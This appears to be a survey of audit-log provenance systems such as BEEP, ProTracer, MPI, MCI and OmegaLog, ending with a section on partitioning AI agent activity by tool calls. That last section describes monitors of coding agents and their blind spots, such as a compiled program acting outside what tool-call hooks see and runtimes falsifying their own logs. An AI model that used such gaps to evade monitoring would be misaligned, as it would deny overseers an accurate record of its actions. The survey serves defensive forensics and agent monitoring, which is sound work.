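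The evidence that BEEP keeps real dependencies comes from three attacks that its own designers staged, where they knew the true path and could check that BEEP had kept it. For the 100 files, nobody established which dependencies were real, so that test measured only the size of the graphs. A method that cut real links as well as false ones would have done just as well or better on it.

BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%, and in most cases by less than 1%. Lee and colleagues measured this on nine programs they could run from scripts or benchmarks, and left out highly interactive ones such as Pine and `bash`.

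The reported average growth of the log is 12.28%. It isn't clear how this was calculated, since the simple average for the 14 programs is 7.6% and the combined size of their logs rose by 11.8%. The differences between programs matter more. Firefox's log grew by 37.1% and Apache's by 22.4%, because a single request passes through several threads, each of which records its units and memory accesses. Most of the others grew by less than 10%. In the 24-hour test, BEEP's entries took up 101 MB of a 700 MB log, making it about 17% larger than the ordinary log alone.

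Log growth also depends on the workload. Ma, Zhai and colleagues, a group that includes all three of BEEP's designers, measured BEEP again in *MPI* to compare it with their later system. This time Firefox's log grew by 42.16% and Apache's by 15.38%. The figure for w3m rose from 5.6% to 38.74%.

### Whether the training runs cover enough

BEEP can only mark the loops and memory accesses that it found during training, so an obvious objection is that people will later use the program in ways the training didn't cover. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-Based Execution Partition (BEEP)*, the slides for their conference talk, consider four possible mistakes:

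| Mistake in training | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| BEEP misses an event loop | This may add false dependencies but doesn't affect correctness |
| BEEP includes a loop that isn't an event loop | BEEP will detect the links between its iterations, so the only cost is overhead |
| BEEP includes a low-level dependence | This may add false links but doesn't affect correctness |
| BEEP misses a workflow dependence | BEEP still detects the workflow if training covers some of the instructions |

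Correctness here seems to mean that the graph contains every real dependency. The reply about extra loops depends on the memory test, because if BEEP divides one job into two units and fails to find the link between them, the graph is missing a dependency. This case and the last row therefore both depend on whether the training runs reveal the links between units.

Lee and colleagues argue that they usually will, because a program passes work around in much the same way whatever the input. Apache, for example, puts every request in the queue. BEEP also doesn't have to find every instruction involved. Suppose a listener writes a web address into a request object and, only for encrypted connections, writes it a second time. If the training runs had no encrypted connections, BEEP marks only the first write. When an encrypted connection arrives later, the worker reads the value from the second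 write, but BEEP attributes it to the first. Because both writes belong to the same unit, BEEP still identifies the right unit, which is all the search requires.

They tested this on five programs with three progressively smaller sets of training runs. For Apache, the sets were three days, one day and five hours of real web requests, and the share of the program's instructions that ran during training fell from 48.2% to 20.7%. BEEP found the same event loops with every set, and the same links in every program except Vim. In Vim, it selected different instructions that accessed the same objects and worked equally well in the cases they tried.

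The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. Two of the five programs, w3m and Pine, have no workflow dependences in memory that could have been missed. The test also left out Firefox, the most complicated program in the study.

The method later failed on Firefox. Ma and colleagues staged an attack in which a developer used Firefox to search for a program and downloaded a malicious one. BEEP's chain from the malicious file broke off at a page from which the developer had gone back several times, because their training runs hadn't included the browser's "Go back" button. After they added a training run that used the button, they got the whole chain. They report that they had to add training inputs for a number of programs, including Firefox, to keep BEEP from losing links.

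"Go back" is a common feature, so the failure weakens the argument that a few ordinary runs are enough. The failure is also hard to notice. Ma and colleagues could see that part of the chain was missing because they knew how their attack had happened. An investigator after a real attack would see a short, seemingly complete graph that ended at an innocent page.

Lee and colleagues concede that BEEP is unlikely to work if no training run covers a workflow at all, but they argue that the training runs should be sufficient for a user because they come from that user's regular activities. An attacker, however, may deliberately use a feature that the user never touches.

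BEEP treats the whole process as a single unit if the program has had no training, or if its code has been obfuscated (deliberately disguised) so that BEEP can't rewrite it. The log for that program then has the same false dependencies as an ordinary audit log, but no real dependencies are lost. Programs in interpreted languages may be harder to divide. The survey included some written in Python and Perl, but the 14 programs that Lee and colleagues instrumented are all compiled from C or C++. When a Python program runs, the binary is the Python interpreter, and the loop that dominates its execution steps through the program's instructions, not a user's requests.

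## Tracking sources per unit instead of logging every event: ProTracer

BEEP removes false dependencies from the graph, but it makes the log larger. An intruder may stay on a machine for months before anyone notices, so investigators need logs that go back that far. BEEP produces about 1 GB of logs per machine per day, so a company would have to store about 30 GB per machine for each month of history.

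*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) keeps BEEP's units but changes what the log contains. BEEP logs every read, and a later query works out which writes each read could have influenced. ProTracer tracks this while the programs are running. For each unit, it keeps a taint set in memory, which lists the sources the unit has read from so far. A read updates the set and produces no log entry. When the unit writes to a file, sends data or creates a process, ProTracer logs that event with the current taint set.

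This saves space because many system calls repeat one another. Ma, Zhang and Xu's slides for *ProTracer* give the example of Vim, which reads a large file in many small pieces. The first read adds the file to the taint set, and the others change nothing. An FTP server receiving a large upload also makes many such calls. If the connection fails before the server has saved anything, the upload leaves no trace in ProTracer's log. This doesn't affect tracing where files came from, but an investigator who wants a list of failed uploads needs another record.

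### The rules

Like BEEP, ProTracer uses training runs to find unit loops and the memory links between units. The rewritten programs report both with special system calls. In the rules below, UT[*p*] is the taint set of the unit that process *p* is currently running, and MT[*a*] is the taint set of memory address *a*. OT[*f*] is a single taint for file *f*, written ⟨*f*, *t*⟩, which stands for everything the file depended on at time *t*.

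| Event | Rule | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File open | OT[*f*] = ⟨*f*, now⟩ | Give the file a taint with the current time |
| File read | UT[*p*] = UT[*p*] ∪ {OT[*f*]} | Add the file's taint to the unit's set |
| File write | log ⟨WRITE, *f*, UT[*p*] ∪ {OT[*f*]}, now⟩ | Log the write with the unit's sources and the file's earlier state |
| Process creation | log ⟨FORK, *p*₂, UT[*p*₁], now⟩ | Log the new process with its parent's sources |
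| Memory write | MT[*a*] = UT[*p*] | Replace the address's set with the unit's set |
| Memory read | UT[*p*] = UT[*p*] ∪ MT[*a*] | Add the address's set to the unit's set |
| Unit entry | UT[*p*] = {⟨*p*, –⟩} | Reset the unit's set to the process alone |

ProTracer treats network connections much like files. It gives each new connection its own ID, adds that ID to a unit's set when the unit receives data over the connection, and writes a log entry when the unit sends data. The memory rules apply only to the few memory accesses marked during training as links between units.

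The last rule is the one that removes false dependencies. Without the reset, a process's taint set would grow for as long as it ran, and each write would list everything the process had read before, as under the conservative rule. With the reset, a unit can get an earlier unit's sources only through a recorded route, such as a file or a marked memory address. (An agent's context window is an obvious difficulty for this assumption.)

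The gain in precision comes from BEEP's partitioning. The other rules decide what goes into the log, and they would work just as well on whole processes, but the false dependencies would remain. Ma and colleagues claim only that tracking taint sets by unit is as precise as logging every event. Alternating between taint sets and log entries mainly saves space and time.

Even the saving in space depends on how a process is divided into units. In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (2018), Hossain, Wang and colleagues consider a process that makes *n* reads and *m* writes. An ordinary log has *m* + *n* entries. If ProTracer treats the process as a single unit, it writes only *m* entries, but each can list up to *n* sources, so the log can grow in proportion to *mn*.

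For the invented agent session of 200 steps, each with three reads and one write, an ordinary log would have 800 entries. With the whole session as one unit, ProTracer would write 200 entries, but together they would list 60,300 input files, one for every dependency under the conservative rule. If each step were a unit and nothing linked the steps, the 200 entries would list only 600. Hossain and colleagues report that the method made logs substantially larger when they tested it without units.

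### Fifteen events and two log entries

Ma and colleagues illustrate the rules with a user who clicks a link to a PDF in a browser, waits for it to open in a PDF reader, and saves a copy.

The browser has two threads. One handles the click and puts the address in a queue. The other takes the address from the queue, downloads the PDF to a temporary file, passes the PDF to the PDF reader through a channel between the two programs, and deletes the temporary file. The reader keeps the PDF in a memory buffer while displaying it. The reader saves the PDF in a later iteration of its event loop, so the save belongs to a different unit.

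In the table, *b* is the browser, *r* is the reader, *f* is the temporary file, *c* is the channel and *o* is the saved copy.

| Time | Event | Unit's taint set afterward | Effect on the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Browser enters a unit | {*b*} | |
| 2 | Browser writes the address to the queue | {*b*} | |
| 3 | Browser enters a new unit | {*b*} | |
| 4 | Browser reads the address from the queue | {*b*} | |
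| 5 | Browser opens a connection, which gets the ID *t*₁ | {*b*} | |
| 6 | Browser receives the PDF | {*b*, ⟨*t*₁, 5⟩} | |
| 7 | Browser writes *f* | {*b*, ⟨*t*₁, 5⟩} | adds an entry for *f* |
| 8 | Browser sends the PDF through *c* | {*b*, ⟨*t*₁, 5⟩} | adds an entry for *c* |
| 9 | Browser deletes *f* | {*b*, ⟨*t*₁, 5⟩} | removes the entry for *f* |
| 10 | Reader enters a unit | {*r*} | |
| 11 | Reader receives the PDF from *c* | {*r*, ⟨*c*, 11⟩} | |
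| 12 | Reader stores the PDF in the buffer | {*r*, ⟨*c*, 11⟩} | |
| 13 | Reader enters a new unit | {*r*} | |
| 14 | Reader reads the buffer | {*r*, ⟨*c*, 11⟩} | |
| 15 | Reader writes *o* | {*r*, ⟨*c*, 11⟩} | adds an entry for *o* |

Two entries remain at the end:

```
 8   WRITE  c   sources: b, <t1, 5>
15   WRITE  o   sources: r, <c, 11>
```

A backward query from the saved copy starts at the second entry, which lists the reader and the channel as it was at time 11. The query then looks for the last write to the channel before time 11 and finds the first entry. This lists the browser and the network connection, so the query has recovered the full route:

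```
connection t1 --> browser --> channel c --> reader --> o
```

Events 12 to 14 show how the reset and the memory rules work together. At time 13, the reader enters a new unit and the channel is removed from its taint set. At time 14, the reader gets the channel back from the buffer. If training had not identified the buffer as a link between units, the entry for the saved copy would list only the reader, and the query would never reach the browser.

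ProTracer can discard the entry for the temporary file because the browser created and deleted the file, and no other process read it. In any other case, ProTracer keeps the earlier entries and also logs the deletion. For example, an attacker might delete a malicious library to hide it, and an investigator would need both the library's history and a record of its deletion.

ProTracer can only remove entries that are still in its memory buffer. It therefore delays writing them to disk until the buffer is nearly full or the machine is fairly idle, which gives programs time to delete their temporary files.

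### Why a file has a single timestamped taint

When the reader received the PDF, its taint set gained one item, ⟨*c*, 11⟩, even though the channel's contents depended on both the browser and the connection. Similarly, a file might depend on hundreds of connections, but a program that reads it receives only one taint. A later query looks up what that taint stood for.

Copying the whole set of sources would be slower and would lose the file's history. Ordinary taint tracking would label the saved PDF with the network connection, so an investigator would know where the PDF came from, but not which programs had handled it or in what order. Ma and colleagues call the list of outside sources "what-provenance" and the chain of events "how-provenance". ProTracer's log contains both because each entry points back to an earlier one.

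The timestamp also distinguishes versions of a file. Suppose a script downloads `report.txt` from site A at time 10. Another program reads the file at time 20 and uses it to write `summary.txt`. At time 30, the script replaces `report.txt` with a version from site B. The log entry for `summary.txt` lists ⟨`report.txt`, 20⟩. The last write before time 20 was the download from site A, so a backward query correctly leaves out site B.

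The paper is inconsistent about when a file gets its timestamp. According to the table of rules, this happens when a process opens the file, but according to the accompanying explanation, it happens when the process reads it. If another process writes to the file between the open and the read, a query based on the opening time would miss that write.

Single taints also let ProTracer process events out of order, which is part of how it avoids slowing programs down. A small kernel module copies each relevant system call, with its time, into shared memory, and a separate background program applies the rules using several threads. Events from the same application stay in order, but different threads can handle different applications. In the PDF example, one thread can process the reader's event at time 11 before another has reached the browser's write at time 8. The first thread can add ⟨*c*,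 11⟩ to the reader's set without knowing what the channel contained, because the later query will determine that.

### Files that a program opens at start-up

Some files stay open for as long as a program runs. Apache, for example, opens its access log at start-up, before its event loop begins, and every request adds a line to it. Under the file-write rule, each line would produce an entry that includes the file's earlier state. This would connect thousands of unrelated requests through one file.

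To avoid this, ProTracer marks such files as global and does not log later operations on them. Ma and colleagues argue that a server's own log usually contains only part of what ProTracer records, so leaving it out loses little information.

The exemption can still hide a real dependency. Suppose an attacker puts malicious text in a web request, Apache copies the text into its access log, and a reporting script later reads the log and runs a command hidden in the text. ProTracer would list the access log as a source of whatever the script wrote. But it would have no record of Apache writing the text to the log, so a backward query would stop there. Lee and colleagues had warned that using a white list to remove unnecessary dependencies may also remove real ones.

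ProTracer treats configuration files and shared libraries differently, because programs usually read them once at start-up and then close them. It logs these reads, since an attacker may have replaced a library. BEEP ignored file accesses before and after the event loop, so logging them at start-up closes at least part of the gap that Wang and colleagues noted in *Lprov*. The paper doesn't describe how a query gets from a later unit to a library loaded at start-up. Presumably, it goes through the process itself, which stays in every unit's taint set after the reset.

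### How much space and time it saved

Ma and colleagues compared ProTracer with BEEP and LogGC, a system that removes unneeded entries from a finished log. In *LogGC*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) monitored a lab machine for six days. By the end of each day, more than 94% of the objects that programs had used, such as files and connections, no longer existed, and most of those had existed only briefly. LogGC searches the log backward and keeps the events that existing files and processes depend on, along with deletions that could matter to an investigation. It needs the complete log, so the machine still has to record and store everything first.

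For the comparison, Ma and colleagues emulated five users for 24 hours each. They ran BEEP and ProTracer at the same time on the same machines and later applied LogGC to BEEP's logs.

| Emulated user's main activity | BEEP (MB) | LogGC (MB) | ProTracer (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a web server and an FTP server | 1,635 | 274 | 30.1 |
| Trying out Linux programs | 568 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Reading documents and watching lectures | 727 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
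| Writing a report in Vim | 1,236 | 59 | 15.7 |
| Watching films and talking to friends | 811 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Average | 995 | 88 | 12.8 |

ProTracer's logs averaged about 13 MB a day, or 1.28% of the size of BEEP's. In three-month runs, ProTracer produced 0.84 GB of logs for the server user and 2.32 GB for the Vim user, while BEEP produced about 151 GB and 160 GB.

LogGC did better than ProTracer for the user who read documents and watched lectures. The video player and PDF viewer created many temporary files, which LogGC could identify from the complete log. ProTracer had written some of their entries to disk before the programs deleted the files.

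The saving also varied between programs. ProTracer's log for Apache was 0.7% of the size of BEEP's, but for Firefox it was 6.6%. A single web page can load content from many servers, and each request creates a log entry. These entries fill the buffer quickly, so ProTracer writes more entries to disk before it can discard the ones for temporary files.

ProTracer slowed server programs by less than 7% in stress tests with up to eight simultaneous requests, and client programs by less than 3.5%. The slides give averages of 4.0% for servers and 1.9% for clients, compared with 27.7% and 16.5% for the standard Linux Audit system. Some of the improvement probably comes from the lighter kernel module, which would help even without taint sets, but the tests don't separate the two effects.

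These figures measure how much longer the programs took, and they leave out most of the work ProTracer did in the background. Ma, Zhai and colleagues found in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking* (2018) that ProTracer continuously used about 95% of one processor during an Apache benchmark. It needed that processor to itself to achieve its low overhead. The machines in the 2016 tests had four cores, so this would be almost a quarter of their computing power. The 2018 paper presents a competing system, which used 4% on average, but the paper's lead author had also designed ProTracer.

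### Five staged attacks

The researchers then staged five attacks, each in the middle of several hours of other activity. Two resembled cases from the BEEP tests: the secret leaked through Vim and the phishing email. In the other three:

- An attacker used a backdoor in an FTP server to open a shell, then installed a second backdoor.
- An administrator stored illegal files in another user's directory and replaced the `ls` program so that it wouldn't list them.
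- A student used an instructor's stolen password to replace a file of exam scores.

The researchers ran backward queries to find the source of each attack and forward queries to find everything it had affected. The FTP attack had only a forward query because the investigation started from the vulnerable server. ProTracer's answer matched BEEP's in all nine comparisons, and the researchers also checked the results against what they knew about the attacks.

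| Attack | Query time, BEEP (s) | Query time, ProTracer (s) | Graph nodes, BEEP | Graph nodes, ProTracer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTP backdoor | 74 | 11 | 580 | 128 |
| Information theft | 39 | 5 | 148 | 82 |
| Illegal storage | 32 | 5 | 388 | 208 |
| Exam scores | 17 | 3 | 432 | 226 |
| Phishing email | 64 | 8 | 864 | 305 |

The node counts are for the forward queries. Both systems found the same outside sources and processes in every case. ProTracer's graphs were smaller because they left out units that only passed data along. In the FTP case, ProTracer also used a single node for a connection that BEEP represented with several. However, four of ProTracer's graphs contained more files than BEEP's because they included libraries and other files from start-up and shutdown. For the FTP attack, ProTracer's graph had 66 files and BEEP's had 37.

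The matching answers are good evidence that ProTracer can omit most events without losing what BEEP would have found. They are much weaker evidence that the units are right, because both systems divide programs in the same places and rely on the same marked memory accesses. If BEEP missed a link between two units, ProTracer would miss it too, and the answers would still agree.

### When the units are wrong or missing

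Like BEEP, ProTracer treats the whole execution as one unit if a program has no event loop or training doesn't find the loop. Each log entry can then list everything the process has read. ProTracer usually treats malware this way too, which Ma and colleagues consider acceptable because an investigator would want to see everything the malware did.

Preparing the programs is also a practical obstacle. Hossain and colleagues doubt that a large company could do it for the hundreds of applications it uses, and note that most companies therefore rely on ordinary logs, which track whole processes.

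ProTracer also depends on the kernel and its background program being intact. If the machine was uncompromised when logging began, the log should show how an attacker took control, but an investigator can't trust entries written after the takeover.

As with BEEP, training can miss a memory link between units, which breaks the path between them. This loss is harder to repair with ProTracer. BEEP's log still contains every read, so an investigator who suspects a gap can ignore the units and search the whole process again. With ProTracer, if a unit read a file during the event loop and the file's taint reached no logged output, the log may contain no record that the process read it.

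## Drawing boundaries from tasks, application logs and user activity

One iteration of an event loop is a good unit for a server because it usually handles one request. In a program with a graphical interface, an iteration can be much smaller than a user's task. Firefox starts a new iteration when the user scrolls, clicks or moves the pointer over a link, and when an internal timer goes off. Many of these iterations act on the same page elements, so memory links join them. Ma and colleagues, who designed MPI, used BEEP to trace an attack they staged on a developer looking for a program to download. They drew each unit as a separate node, and five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs produced thousands of nodes.

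The file-sharing program Transmission is a more extreme case. Its main loop wakes once a second to update the status of its downloads, so downloading a single file can take thousands of iterations. Units this small often contain no system calls, but BEEP still fills the log with their markers.

An investigator has to rejoin such units to see the task they belong to, which works only if the training runs revealed all the relevant memory links. BEEP also has to modify every program it divides. Later systems use other sources for boundaries and aim to produce larger units, avoid the training or leave programs unmodified.

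### Tasks that a developer marks: MPI and autoMPI

A program that handles several tasks usually keeps a data structure for each one, such as a record for every open browser tab. MPI uses these structures to draw boundaries between tasks. A developer adds a few annotations to the source code, and when the program is compiled, MPI finds the places where the program can switch tasks and inserts code that records each switch in the audit log.

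| Annotation | What it marks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | A variable that changes when the program switches tasks | Vim's pointer to the text the user is editing |
| Identifier | A value that distinguishes one task from another | The full path of the file in Vim |
| Channel | A variable that carries data between tasks | Vim's copy-and-paste buffer |
| Delegator | A job that one thread hands to another | Firefox's request to open a connection |

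With these annotations, all the keystrokes in one file belong to one unit, and pasting text into another file links the two files' units.

MPI uses delegators to track work that passes between threads. When Firefox loads a page, separate threads look up the address, fetch the data and decode the images, and each thread works for several tabs in turn. MPI stores the tab's ID with every job that the main thread hands over, and the thread that picks up the job works under that ID until it starts another job. BEEP would have to discover the same handovers from memory accesses during training.

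In Firefox, which has about 8 million lines of code, 36 annotations were enough for MPI to find 6,867 places to insert its own code. Ma and colleagues' test runs reached fewer than 20% of such places in the programs they list, so a method that learned the places from those runs would have missed most of them.

Someone still has to choose the right data structures, but MPI includes a tool that suggests candidates. It compares a run with one task to a run with two, for example one open tab and then two, and looks for structures that appear twice as often in the second run. Ma and colleagues annotated 46 task structures, of which the tool had ranked 36 first, 8 second and 2 third. They spent minutes to hours finalizing the annotations.

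MPI can also divide the same execution in several ways at once. In one staged case, an FTP administrator accidentally gave many users access to a folder of classified files and then wanted to know who had downloaded what. The size of the graph depended on the choice of unit:

| Unit | Nodes in the graph |
| --- | --- |
| One command (BEEP) | 962 |
| One connection (MPI) | 224 |
| One user (MPI) | 78 |

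The smallest graph suits the administrator's question, since one person may connect from several addresses. But larger units can bring back false dependencies. If a user downloaded one file at home and another at a café, the graph with one unit per user would link both files to both addresses. The best unit size depends on what the investigator wants to know, but a developer has to annotate units of that size before the attack happens.

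Ma and colleagues tested MPI on 13 attacks from earlier papers, and it found the cause of every one. It created 25% as many units as BEEP on average, and fewer than 1% as many in an attack that involved Transmission. The final graphs shrank much less, to 92% of BEEP's nodes and 83% of its edges, because most of the attacks followed simple paths that BEEP already traced well. As with BEEP's test on 100 files, these figures measure only graph size.

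MPI needs a program's source code and, like BEEP, treats a program it can't divide as a single unit. Annotating a program incompletely is riskier than leaving it undivided, because a real dependency can disappear from the graph if a developer marks the tasks but overlooks a channel between them.

*autoMPI*, by Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, automates more of the work. It also compares a run with one task to a run with two, but it then analyzes the code of the functions that differ to find the exact variables to annotate. To find a channel in a text editor, the user runs a test that copies text from one file to another.

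On 12 programs, autoMPI found every indicator variable that the researchers had identified by hand, with an average precision of 72.5%. All its suggestions were correct for seven programs, but only 3 of 35 were correct for Vim, which took more than two hours to analyze. A developer can reject a wrong suggestion, so these errors are less serious than missed variables. But the developer still has to design the tests and find the delegators by hand, and the accuracy test didn't include Firefox, where delegators matter most. The paper's results for attacks and log sizes repeat MPI's figures, so they aren't independent evidence that the method works.

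### Models built in advance: MCI

MPI has to be in place before an attack. MCI needs only the ordinary audit log and copies of the programs, so an investigator can apply it to a log that already exists.

*MCI*, by Kwon, Wang and colleagues, uses LDX, a tool that tests directly whether an input influences an output. LDX runs a program twice side by side, changes one input in the second run and compares the outputs. This doubles the computing power the program needs, which is a heavy load for a machine in everyday use. MCI therefore uses LDX only in advance, on a separate machine, to build models of common actions such as saving a file in Vim or following a link in Firefox.

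A model in MCI is a short sequence of system calls, about ten on average, with links between calls that influence one another. It has placeholders for files and connections. When MCI finds a matching sequence in a real log, it adds the model's links to the graph. Each match works roughly like a unit, and matches that share a system call form a longer chain.

Matching is difficult because actions overlap in the log. Suppose a model consists of a read from a connection followed by a write to a file. If the log contains three reads and then three writes, their order doesn't show which read belongs with which write. MCI first finds the model's calls that act on the same file or connection, since the log shows which calls do. It then searches for the model's other calls in the gaps between them.

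In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, an employee uses Vim to steal company data. He copies a few lines from the file `data2`, then finds more recent information in `data3`, copies that instead and pastes it into an encrypted file. BEEP links the encrypted file to both sources, because both copies passed through the same buffer. MCI has separate models for copying with and without pasting, so it links the encrypted file only to `data3`.

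The main test used a week of activity from a set of common programs, which produced a 732 GB log with 3.7 billion events. Kwon and colleagues replayed the activity under LDX to find the true dependencies.

| Program | False dependencies | Missed dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Transmission | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| CUPS (printing) | 0% | 0.8% |
| Alpine (email) | 0% | 0.3% |
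| 12 other programs | 0% | 0% |

Firefox is difficult because web pages also cause system calls, some of which look like the browser's own. Transmission's threads coordinate through memory, which leaves no trace in the log. The errors for CUPS came from variations on actions that the models covered.

Kwon and colleagues also compared MCI with BEEP on 100 randomly chosen files and connections. Unlike BEEP's own test on 100 files, this comparison estimated how many links were wrong. BEEP's rates were 12.8% for false dependencies and 0.3% for missed ones, while both of MCI's were 0.1%. MCI's rate for false dependencies is hard to reconcile with the 8.3% for Firefox, which produced more than half of the events in the log. The sample may have included few of Firefox's difficult cases.

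Both tests favour MCI somewhat. LDX built the models and also supplied the correct answers, so a mistake in LDX could go unnoticed. The researchers also built the models from typical uses of the programs, and the week's activity was typical too. An attacker who did something unusual might produce a sequence that matches no model, and MCI could not then recover a link that ran through memory.

MCI keeps work off the user's machine by leaving it for later analysis. Building a model took about four minutes on average, and each program needed only 3 to 12 models. But matching the models against the week's log took almost four days, after nearly five hours of indexing.

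### The program's own log messages: OmegaLog

Many programs already log messages about their tasks, as Apache does in its access log. Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020), in *OmegaLog*, use such messages as boundaries, which avoids altering programs that a company may have no right to modify. Their first example is a web server that answers two requests:

```
1  receive  10.0.0.1
2  read     index.html
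3  send     10.0.0.1
4  write    access.log   (request for index.html)
5  receive  10.0.8.1
6  read     form.html
7  send     10.0.8.1
8  write    access.log   (request for form.html)
```

In an ordinary graph, the reply on line 7 depends on both pages. If the message on line 4 ends the first unit, the false link to `index.html` disappears. The investigator can also read the messages to learn what each unit was doing.

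OmegaLog works in three stages:

1. Before an investigation, it analyzes each program's binary to find the messages the program can write and the orders in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module adds the time and the process and thread IDs to each message, because several threads may write to the same log.
3. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to the possible orders and closes a unit when the program has completed a pass through its event loop.

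A log message's position in the loop affects whether it can mark a unit boundary. Redis, a database program, writes one message after it accepts a connection and another when the connection closes. If the first message marked the boundary, the system call that accepted the connection would fall outside its own unit. OmegaLog therefore divides Redis's activity only at the second message.

In a staged attack on an online shop, the attacker hid a database command in a web request and stole the site's passwords. The shop's web server hadn't logged the contents of the request, so its log alone couldn't connect the request to the theft. OmegaLog started from the suspicious query in the database log and followed the units back through the web server to the attacker's address.

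The approach depends on what programs log. Hassan and colleagues examined 79 long-running programs and found useful messages in the event loops of 64. In 17 of these 64, the messages appear only at the most detailed logging level, meant for diagnosing faults, so an administrator has to turn that level on. Of the 17 programs in the survey with a graphical interface, 12 had no useful messages, and none of the four PDF readers logged the opening of a file. OmegaLog also can't yet handle programs that register functions to run when an event occurs, as most graphical programs do.

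The binary analysis can also miss messages. It recovered at least 91% of the logging statements in 14 of the 18 programs tested, but only 64% in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download tool `wget`. Those two programs pass their messages through a translation library that the analysis couldn't follow. If a message doesn't fit the expected order, OmegaLog searches further along the possible orders for a match, so a missing message doesn't always lead to a wrong boundary.

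OmegaLog slowed programs by 4% on average. Hassan and colleagues measured this against programs that already had the necessary logging turned on, so the figure excludes any slowdown caused by the detailed logging.

### User activity and logon sessions

*ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) defines a unit by what the user is doing, such as reading one email in Thunderbird or visiting one website in Chrome. It works from a log of system calls and doesn't alter the programs, but someone must first carry out a set of guided runs for each program.

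In a guided run, a person repeats an action, such as opening a link in a new tab, and marks the start of each repetition. ProPatrol then finds the longest series of system calls that occurs in the same order every time, even if other calls come in between, and uses it as the action's signature. When the signature for opening a new website or email appears in a later log, ProPatrol starts a new unit. A different signature shows that the user has returned to an earlier unit. ProPatrol assigns the system calls that follow to the active unit.

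Milajerdi and colleagues staged five attacks through browsers, email and chat programs, and ProPatrol identified the responsible unit each time. It slowed the machine by less than 2% on average. However, they assume that each attack begins with a user action, such as opening a malicious page.

They also assume that only one unit is active at a time. If a page in a background tab downloads a file while the user reads another page, this assumption alone would assign the download to the wrong page. Chrome makes this less likely because it can run different websites in separate processes. ProPatrol relies on programs that separate their work in this way, and a company that uses it has to restrict its staff to such programs for email, chat and browsing. ProPatrol would be a poor fit for an AI agent that works for hours on one request, because the user does nothing in the meantime that could mark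 a boundary.

HADES, Liu and colleagues' system for Windows networks, divides activity into logon sessions, a larger unit that covers the period between logging in to a machine and logging out. The operating system already tracks sessions, so nobody has to train or annotate each program. But a session can last all day, and everything that happens in it then belongs to one unit.

### Three sources of a boundary

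A boundary can be inferred from a program's behaviour, as in BEEP, MCI and ProPatrol. A developer can declare it, as in MPI, or the program can report it, as in OmegaLog. The choice determines who does the work and which errors are likely. Four of these systems have results for Transmission, though the researchers measured different things:

| System | What it needs for Transmission | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
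| BEEP | Training runs and an altered binary | Thousands of units per download; log grows by 18.4% |
| MPI | Source code and seven annotations | One unit per downloaded file; log grows by 0.12% |
| MCI | Three models built in advance | 3.8% false and 5.2% missed dependencies |
| OmegaLog | A kernel module and the program's log | Analysis recovers 78% of the logging statements |

Inferring boundaries requires nothing from the program's developers, but it can fail on behaviour that nobody tried in advance. A compromised program can also falsify boundaries inferred from its behaviour, so researchers have proposed integrity checks.

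A declared boundary matches a task that people recognize if a developer with access to the source code has anticipated what an investigator will ask. The likely errors are making a unit too large for the investigator's question and forgetting a channel between units.

Reported boundaries take little extra work to obtain when a program already logs its tasks, as an agent runtime does with tool calls. But start and finish messages don't show which earlier data a task used, so the graph can miss a dependency between two tasks even when they are divided correctly.

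## Using tool calls as units

An agent runtime has to track where every tool call starts and ends, and each call has a name and arguments that describe the requested action. BEEP needed training runs to find a program's event loops. Agents don't need this step because the runtime already reports boundaries that correspond to small, recognizable tasks.

An investigator can find where each tool call starts and ends afterward from Claude Code's session file, which lists the calls, or use a monitor that receives each call as it happens. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software, describes a monitor called Prempti, which attaches a hook to Claude Code. The hook runs before every tool call and passes on the tool's name, the command or file path, and the working directory. Prempti's main purpose is to block dangerous calls, but it also has a mode that only logs them. Because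 the hook runs before the call, the end time has to come from elsewhere, such as the session file or the next request to the model, which contains the result.

AgentSight reads the model traffic before encryption, so it can obtain the calls without the runtime's help. According to the current documentation by Zheng and colleagues, this works for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but not for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For Cursor, AgentSight reads local session files instead. Zheng and colleagues warn that logs under an agent's control can be incomplete or altered, so a compromised runtime could falsify boundaries taken from them.

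A tool call is only a request, and much can happen while the runtime carries it out. If an agent writes a malicious program and runs it, Prempti receives the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but nothing about what `./main` does. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules on agents in the kernel because checks on tool calls miss system actions that bypass the tool layer. The audit log can show every file that `./main` opens but doesn't record tool calls, so an investigator who wants to use tool calls as units has to join the audit log with a record of the calls.

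### Matching system calls to tool calls

When the agent runs `make` in the shell, the runtime starts a shell, the shell starts `make`, and `make` starts several compilers. All these processes belong to the process tree that the runtime started for the tool call, so their system calls can be assigned to that call. The Read tool runs inside the runtime, so ancestry doesn't help, and the investigator has to use timing to assign the file access to the call in progress.

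A simple procedure would combine the two:

1. If a process descends from one that the runtime started for a tool call, assign its system calls to that call.
2. If the runtime itself made the system call while exactly one tool call was in progress, assign it to that call.
3. Otherwise, leave the system call with the process as a whole and apply the conservative rule.

The last step prevents missed dependencies in uncertain cases, much as BEEP treats a program as one unit when it can't divide it. This procedure is inferred from how runtimes work and has not been tested as a system. Existing monitors do parts of it, and their results show where it can go wrong.

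To connect an action to a model's reply, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the reply contains the same file name, address or command as the action (Zheng et al.). If a user takes ten seconds to approve a command, the timing check would presumably fail, leaving only the other two.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It links a call to a process only if exactly one process matches the command and started within three seconds of the call (the default window). The rule still links the call to the wrong process if the right one is missing from the record and a single similar one fits. Wong and Chen confirmed this with artificial event logs.

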